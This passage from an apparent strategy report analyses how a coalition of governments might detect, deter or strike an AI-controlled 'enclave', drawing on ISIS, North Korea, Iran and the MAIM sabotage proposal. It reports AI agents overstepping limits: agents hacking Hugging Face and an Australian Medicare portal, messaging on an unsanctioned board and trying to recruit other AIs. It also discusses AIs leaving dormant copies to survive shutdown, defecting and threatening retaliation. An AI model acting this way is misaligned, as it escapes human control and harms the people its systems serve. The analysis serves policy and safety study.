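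Some people also did business with the Islamic State. The French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in an American court in 2022 to paying it and another armed group about $6 million, mostly to keep a factory in Syria running. The US Treasury accused a businessman of buying oil from the Islamic State for the Syrian government, even though the two were at war.

The coalition against the Islamic State won cheaply by the standards of a great war. The Pentagon put the American cost at $14.3 billion by the end of June 2017, or about $5 billion a year, which is less than 0.01% of world output. The Islamic State had tens of thousands of fighters but no air force and hardly any industry, and it captured or bought most of its heavy weapons. The case shows that governments can form a large coalition within six months when the enemy is brutal, conspicuous and weak. It provides almost no evidence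 that they would commit 10% or 40% of their industry, or that they would stay united against an enemy that could hit their cities with missiles.

The Islamic State survived the loss of its territory. In early 2019 the United Nations estimated that it still had 14,000 to 18,000 members in Iraq and Syria, and it also had branches in Africa and Asia. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that an AI system might likewise leave dormant copies on many devices and restart when governments relaxed their controls, so he wants governments to keep the controls until they have eliminated the threat. A coalition would have to stay together for this stage as well, after its most visible reason for existing had gone.

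### What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Governments had some experience with uncontrolled AI agents in 2026, though none of the incidents involved an enclave. The agents held no territory and built no factories, and their developers could still stop them. The incidents are mainly useful as evidence of how quickly governments find out and how they respond.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

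Australia's government learned of a breach about 12 weeks after it happened. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

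It therefore took about 92 days for the prime minister's office to find out. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine passed within the government. An enclave that doubled every year would grow by only 19% in 92 days, but a coalition would only just be learning of the problem.

The damage was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had seen aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. The government still ordered a review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It plans a safety regulator that could impose large penalties, including on companies that refuse independent checks of their models. One proposal, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after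 OpenAI's Medicare breach*, would make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model from doing harm.

Most of this was still only a plan in December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations asked officials to consider deadlines for reporting incidents but created no duty to report. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

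In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a direct line for reporting incidents, a step towards the back channel that RAND's players had wanted. They could not agree on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". The line was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

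Later that month, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments appear willing to warn each other about accidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than bombing or blockading a target together.

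A direct line also works only if the country at fault knows what has happened. In the July attack, the victim noticed before OpenAI did. If American officials had called Beijing that week, they could not have said whose agents were responsible.

### Whose side would other AI systems take?

A coalition would probably use AI systems to search for the enclave, plan the attack and control many of the weapons. These systems might help the coalition, refuse to take part, or side with the enclave, and they might not all do the same thing.

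Some evidence suggests that AI agents will cooperate without permission. The agents in the July attack were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the open internet in about one run in 12. CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* reports that at least one agent left detailed instructions for other AI systems to try to recruit them.

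This evidence is limited. The July agents came from one company, and about 500 of them didn't join the attack. An attempt to recruit other systems doesn't show that any would accept. An AI system with different goals might lose as much as people would if the enclave won. Developers also train their systems to obey their users, but governments would find it harder to rely on that training if the enclave's own AI had received similar training and escaped control anyway.

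Some AI systems might stay neutral. Developers often train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a model might likewise refuse to help attack the enclave. Neutrality would hurt the coalition more than the enclave, because the coalition would run most of the world's AI systems. In the earlier example, the enclave ran 5% of those systems, so the coalition would lose a 19-to-one advantage if all of its own refused to help. Governments could train military versions that accepted such orders, but they would need to do it before a crisis.

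The risk of defection depends on how many different systems the coalition uses. In the earlier combat example, the coalition would lose if about 44% of its weapons changed sides. Suppose one AI model controls all the weapons and has a 10% chance of defecting. The coalition then has a 10% chance of losing in this way. If five unrelated models each control a fifth of the weapons and each has the same 10% chance, at least three must defect, and the chance of that is

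10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The gain disappears if similar training makes the five models defect together. It would be largest if the coalition's members had built their models independently, so the rivalry between the United States and China could help.

Even a government that suspected its AI systems might hesitate to turn them off. Gruetzemacher considers one kind of accidental loss of control in which people have relied on AI so long that they have lost essential skills or cannot agree to shut it down. His strongest emergency measures include cutting power and halting production, which would themselves do enormous harm. He recommends preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it. His milder measures include AI systems designed to fight an escaped one, but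 governments would have to trust those systems too.

The choice comes down to comparing two losses. Let *p* be the chance that a government's AI systems would defect, *L* the loss if they did, and *C* the cost of switching them off. Switching them off is worthwhile if

p > C / L

Suppose defection would cost a country half its annual output. If shutting down its AI systems would cost 5% of output, it should do so once the chance of defection exceeded 10%. If it depended on them so heavily that a shutdown would cost 30%, it should wait until the chance exceeded 60%.

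Members of the coalition would therefore disagree even if they had the same evidence and fear of retaliation. A country that used little AI might want an immediate shutdown, while one whose hospitals, banks and army ran on it would ask for more proof. The enclave could widen this disagreement by selling AI services cheaply to the countries most likely to oppose it. A country that regularly practised running its power stations and hospitals without AI would lower its *C* and could act on weaker evidence.

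## Deterrence theory and its record: threats of catastrophic retaliation

A coalition that had found an enclave and agreed to act might still hold back for fear of catastrophic retaliation, even if it was sure to win the war. To deter an attack this way, the enclave would only need a weapon that the coalition feared and could not destroy first. It would not need to match the coalition's industry or shoot down its missiles.

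### What makes a threat work

Strategists call the threat of catastrophic retaliation deterrence by punishment. It can discourage even an attack that would succeed, whereas bunkers and interceptors deter by denial, by making an attack likely to fail. Thomas Schelling, an economist who influenced American nuclear strategy, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why nuclear weapons made punishment so important. An army once had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy cities while the army defending them is still intact.

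A threat of catastrophic retaliation can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, expects enough of the defender's weapons to survive a first strike, and believes the defender would use them.

A weapon can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system that could help launch its missiles even if an American attack had killed its leaders. Soviet officials kept it secret, so it couldn't make an American president more cautious. An enclave that stayed hidden couldn't deter anyone either, but if it revealed itself too early, the coalition might attack before the enclave's weapons were ready.

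Making an attacker believe the threat is harder, because retaliation can't undo an attack that has already happened. A government with something left to lose might prefer to surrender. Schelling considered ways for a defender to give up some control over the decision. It can arrange for retaliation to follow automatically, or it can let a crisis become so dangerous that war might start regardless of what anyone intends.

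Schelling also pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise. A gunman who threatens to shoot a man for taking another step must also convince him that he won't be shot if he stops. An AI enclave might find this promise harder to make than the threat. Suppose the coalition thinks that attacking would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, but that leaving the enclave alone would bring a 30% chance, because the AI system might later use the same weapons for its own purposes. The coalition would then have good reason to attack even though it believed the threat.

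### How North Korea armed in time

North Korea is the best-known case of a weak state that protects itself by threatening retaliation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that the country has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state could hardly have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Fearon argues that its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, even by enemies with much larger economies. If the same were true of an enclave, it could survive with far less industry than the combat models require.

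North Korea's nuclear arsenal is small but growing. NDTV's *Why US Strikes On Iran Will Harden North Korea's Nuclear Resolve* cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of up to 50 warheads and enough material for roughly 40 more. The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare* reports that satellite images in April 2026 showed that North Korea had essentially finished another uranium-enrichment building at Yongbyon.

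North Korea first had to survive the years before it had any warheads. In June 1994 the United States drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. According to Park and Kidron's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with President Clinton not to attack. Kim said a war would kill countless people and ruin the South Korean economy. Much of Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that American commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. Kim told an American diplomat fourteen years later that he regretted his pleas, but they may not have been decisive, because former president Jimmy Carter's talks in Pyongyang that month also helped to end the crisis.

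For the 12 years before North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, conventional artillery aimed at Seoul helped protect the programme. An enclave would also need protection while it prepared its main threat, but it might have no comparable target within range.

Later American presidents considered killing North Korea's leaders but dropped the idea because it risked nuclear or conventional war, according to Joel Wit, a former State Department official whose book is discussed in Kuhn's *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's* (2026). In 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy killed its top leadership, and in March 2026 it added this requirement to its constitution. The law follows Schelling's advice about removing the decision about whether to retaliate, but foreigners can't check whether North Korean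 officers would obey it.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel attacked three countries before they had nuclear weapons. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had not yet started running. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

Syria had missiles and a large stock of chemical weapons when Israel bombed its reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. Israel knew about these weapons and could not have destroyed them all, but it judged, correctly, that Syria would not start a war over one building. Israel also kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. A threat to use such weapons may be believable when an army is marching on the capital but not when an attacker destroys a single site.

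Iran had threatened for years to retaliate with missiles. Its Lebanese ally Hezbollah also had tens of thousands of rockets within range of Israel, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants only after crippling Hezbollah in 2024. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. Israel and the United States had evidently thought such losses worth bearing. American bombs badly damaged Fordow, and both countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

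Park and Kidron conclude that the main difference between these cases was that Israel was willing to bear the costs of war and South Korea was not. But the expected costs also differed greatly. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 seemed likely to impose losses on Israel comparable to those American commanders expected in Korea.

An early attack does not necessarily end a nuclear programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had not committed to building a bomb before the raid on Osirak, and began a determined secret effort afterwards. That effort produced the disguised plant at Tarmiya. Other governments also learn from such attacks. *Has Iran Learned the North Korea Lesson* (2026) quotes Kim Jong Un as saying the war on Iran proved North Korea right to keep its weapons. An AI system planning an enclave could draw the same conclusion and arm sooner.

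The cases suggest that having dangerous weapons protects a site only if the attacker expects losses out of proportion to what it would gain. But four countries are too few to establish a rule, and nobody can observe a war that deterrence prevented.

### Whether the weapons would survive

North Korea's threat works only if some of its missiles would survive an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that the survival of nuclear forces is becoming less certain. Countries have protected these forces mainly by hardening and hiding them, but more accurate weapons make hardening less effective, and better sensors make it easier to find missile launchers that move by road. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about an 80% chance by 2017.

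If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of ten silos, about eight silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate, but only 0.4 at the 2017 rate. Even then, the chance that at least one survived would be

1 − (1 − 0.2²)¹⁰ ≈ 34%

assuming that the warheads fail independently. An attacker that could not bear to lose a city would probably think this too dangerous. An attacker that feared something worse from waiting might not.

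Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would all have to work as planned on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. The defender could also add decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. He thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder. He relies partly on Edward Geist's work on combining data from many sensors, which also led RAND's researchers to expect deception to favour the hider.

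Lieber and Press's argument is more convincing for small, fixed arsenals, and Fearon's for large, varied ones. A young enclave would probably begin with a small arsenal at a few sites. It could add weapons and disperse them later, so its deterrent would be weakest early on, when the coalition would have the best chance of winning anyway.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders might attack because they were wrong about these odds. If a government expects its rival to manage a disarming strike soon, it may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible.

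### What changes when an AI system makes the threat

Fearon wrote about states that use AI and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. An AI enclave would differ from North Korea in at least three ways.

The enclave might be immune to some of the harm it threatened. A government that released a biological weapon would risk infecting its own people, which makes the threat harder to believe. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that such weapons may not affect AI systems. But if the enclave still bought parts abroad, it would be threatening its own suppliers, and a nuclear or cyber war could damage its machines as well as everyone else's.

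An enclave might also have no population to hold hostage. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each can destroy the other's cities. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, points out that if any AI system can serve as a soldier, there may be no AI civilians whom people could offer to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians. The coalition could still threaten the enclave's factories, but it might plan to destroy those anyway.

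Finally, the AI system might have copies outside the enclave that could carry out its threat after the enclave was destroyed. The coalition would have trouble proving that no such copies existed. Destroying all of them would also be harder than killing a state's leaders, which is itself an unreliable way to defeat a state. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that Iran's government survived the deaths of many senior figures, even though the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with exceptionally good intelligence.

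But copies could also make the threat less believable. An AI system that could survive the loss of its enclave by staying hidden on other people's computers would have a good reason not to reveal itself by retaliating. If it had no copies elsewhere, it would have nothing left to protect once the enclave fell, and whether it then retaliated would depend on its goals, which outsiders might not know.

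Because of these differences, a war with an enclave might be hard to limit. In human wars, both sides often respect obvious boundaries, such as a river or the distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Goldstein gives an example in which each side receives a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it receives 0 and the other receives 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile for a side only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

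An enclave would at least have a border, unlike AI systems scattered across the internet. Goldstein suggests that people could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a boundary to recognise. A coalition worried about an enclave's growth would probably find this unattractive.

### Invasion and embargo

A threat of mass killing is most believable as a response to an attack that would destroy the defender, and it works less well against smaller attacks. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, although Russia had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads. A coalition might similarly destroy one of an enclave's substations, wait, and then destroy another. Each time, the enclave would have to decide whether the loss of one substation justified catastrophic retaliation.

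Deterrence is weaker still against an embargo. In 2017 the United Nations banned most of North Korea's main exports. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell by 86% the next year, but North Korea did not use its nuclear weapons to make anyone trade. Schelling thought that compelling an enemy to act was usually harder than deterring it from acting. An enclave under embargo would have to compel dozens of governments to resume sales, and no single government would be responsible for the shortage.

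Deterrence would therefore be most useful to an enclave that was already self-sufficient. An enclave that still depended on imports could deter any invasion and still slowly run down without them. A self-sufficient enclave would need its deterrent only to prevent attacks while it grew.

Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by raising the risk of disaster. The stronger side doesn't automatically win, because the side that cares more about the outcome may accept more risk. An enclave fighting for its existence would presumably care a great deal. But if the coalition believed that its own survival was also at stake, neither side would have an obvious reason to stop raising the risk.

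### Bargaining with an enclave that is growing stronger

Most disputes end without war, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Fearon set out the standard model of this in 1995, and Goldstein applies it to a conflict between humans and AI systems of broadly human-level power.

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the prize. On average, A would get *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B would get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 50% and *d* is 20%, each side would get 0.4. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize and B the rest.

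The model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p*A and B puts A's chance at *p*B, no deal will satisfy both when

*p*A − *p*B > *d* / (1 − *d*)

With *d* at 20%, a disagreement of more than 25 percentage points is enough for war. A coalition that thought it had a 90% chance of winning would fight an enclave that put the coalition's chance at 60%. Goldstein expects large disagreements, because nobody has fought such a war and AI capabilities are hard to measure. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

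War can happen even when both sides agree about the odds, if one side is growing stronger. Let the prize be worth 1 in each of two periods. The coalition's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and war costs the coalition cW and the enclave cE. Whoever wins in the first period keeps the prize in both periods, so attacking in the first period is worth 2p1 − cW to the coalition.

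If the coalition waits, the enclave can offer it at most the whole of the first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the enclave could expect 1 − p2 − cE from fighting, so it would concede no more than p2 + cE. It could promise more in advance, but nothing would make it keep the promise. The coalition therefore attacks if

2p1 − cW > 1 + p2 + cE

If p1 is 0.9, p2 is 0.5, and both costs are 0.1, attacking is worth 1.7 to the coalition and waiting is worth at most 1.6. The coalition therefore attacks, even if the enclave offers it everything in the first period. This is the commitment problem. If the enclave can retaliate, raising the coalition's cost cW to 0.3, attacking is worth only 1.5 and the coalition waits.

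The more the enclave expects to grow, the more harm it has to threaten. The next table keeps p1 at 0.9 and cE at 0.1.

| Coalition's chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war at which the coalition stops attacking (cW) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |

The coalition expects less damage from retaliation if it thinks it might destroy the weapons first. In the example, retaliation adds 0.2 to cW. If the coalition thought it had a 60% chance of destroying the weapons first, it would add only 0.08. Attacking would then be worth 1.62, slightly more than waiting.

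The calculation also assumes that the coalition gets the best possible deal in the second period. If the enclave got its best possible deal instead, it would offer only p2 − cW, just enough to stop the coalition from fighting. With cW at 0.3, that offer is 0.2. Waiting would then be worth 1.2 in total to the coalition, so it would attack. The weapons that make an attack more damaging to the coalition now would also let the enclave demand more later. The coalition would prefer to wait only if cW exceeded 0.8, rather than 0.2.

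Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly, including larger training runs and self-improvement. Sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones. If the coalition's chance of winning fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, waiting would be worth up to 1.9, so the coalition would have no reason to attack.

A verified halt to growth would work even better. If p2 stayed at 0.9, waiting would be worth up to 2. But the enclave would have to let in inspectors, who might learn where its weapons were. Goldstein notes a similar difficulty with off-switches, since an AI system that accepts one gives up power and may not get it back.

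Readers of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on LessWrong objected that neither humans nor AI systems form a single party, and that a dangerous AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. An enclave under one management would be more unified than AI systems in general, but the coalition against it would still consist of many governments. The government that gained most from attacking might not be the one that suffered the retaliation. If the United States had bombed North Korea in 1994, South Korea would have suffered most of the casualties.

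### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI system that could dominate it. Governments that expected sabotage might not start such projects. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The threatened measures range from covert interference and cyberattacks to bombing data centres, and could extend to targets unrelated to AI. One proposed trigger for sabotage is fully automated AI research.

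Despite its name, MAIM has little in common with mutual assured destruction, because its attacks are meant to stop a dangerous capability before it exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The deterrer needs a red line that the rival cannot avoid crossing, that outsiders can monitor and that everyone understands. The deterrer must also have the means and the will to act, the threatened loss must exceed the expected gain, and the rival must respond to losses and gains. MIRI thinks automated research is a poor red line, because AI systems take over research gradually and outsiders can't easily measure how far this has gone.

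MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed American and Chinese projects but never halted them.

Others object that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that abandoning an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also report that Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM would lack the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence.

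Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on neither, because sabotage can stop a project without punishing anyone. They add that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, since protecting a project takes money and effort away from research. They think most of the dangers critics describe come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair reply to complaints about escalation, but it doesn't answer MIRI's point that sabotage may only cause delay. A delay could be valuable, though, if governments used it to reach an agreement.

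### What this means for striking an enclave early

In one respect, an enclave would be easier to deter than a secret research project, because it would need industry that is hard to hide. MIRI suggests drawing red lines earlier in AI production, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computers. A coalition could announce, for example, that it would not tolerate an advanced chip factory that no government controlled.

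Such a threat would work better on people than on the AI system. A company or host government has other property, trade and citizens to protect, so it might refuse to start building. By Rehman and colleagues' reasoning, an AI system that expected to lose its independence whether it gave in or was bombed would have little reason to give in. The coalition would have to offer it something better than destruction, such as permission to keep running under supervision.

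Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating in steps, so that the other side can see what is coming and back down. This makes sense between governments that want to avoid war. But two years of warnings would give an enclave that doubled every year time to grow fourfold and prepare its retaliation. Skipping the warnings would increase the risk of bombing a harmless factory.

The coalition might also have few options between sanctions and bombing, so it could escalate quickly from one to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a threat of sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from getting AI systems but weak enough for rival governments to break in. An enclave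 that ran only its own software would have no reason to keep its security that weak.

One strike might not be enough. Destroying 90% of an enclave's industry would set it back 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if it could resume doubling annually. The coalition would have to strike again before then, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, and the enclave would have spent the time between strikes learning how to protect its retaliatory weapons.

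RAND researchers have suggested relying less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry better able to withstand attacks. Both papers are about rivalry between states, but resilience would also affect bargaining with an enclave.

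In the two-period example, suppose that better defences against disease and cyberattack halved the loss from a war with retaliation, from 0.3 to 0.15. Attacking would then be worth 1.65, and the coalition would attack. But if the same defences also raised its chance of winning later from 0.5 to 0.6, waiting would be worth up to 1.7 and could be the better choice. Better defences therefore make an early strike less necessary only if they also protect the outside world against the stronger enclave it would face later.
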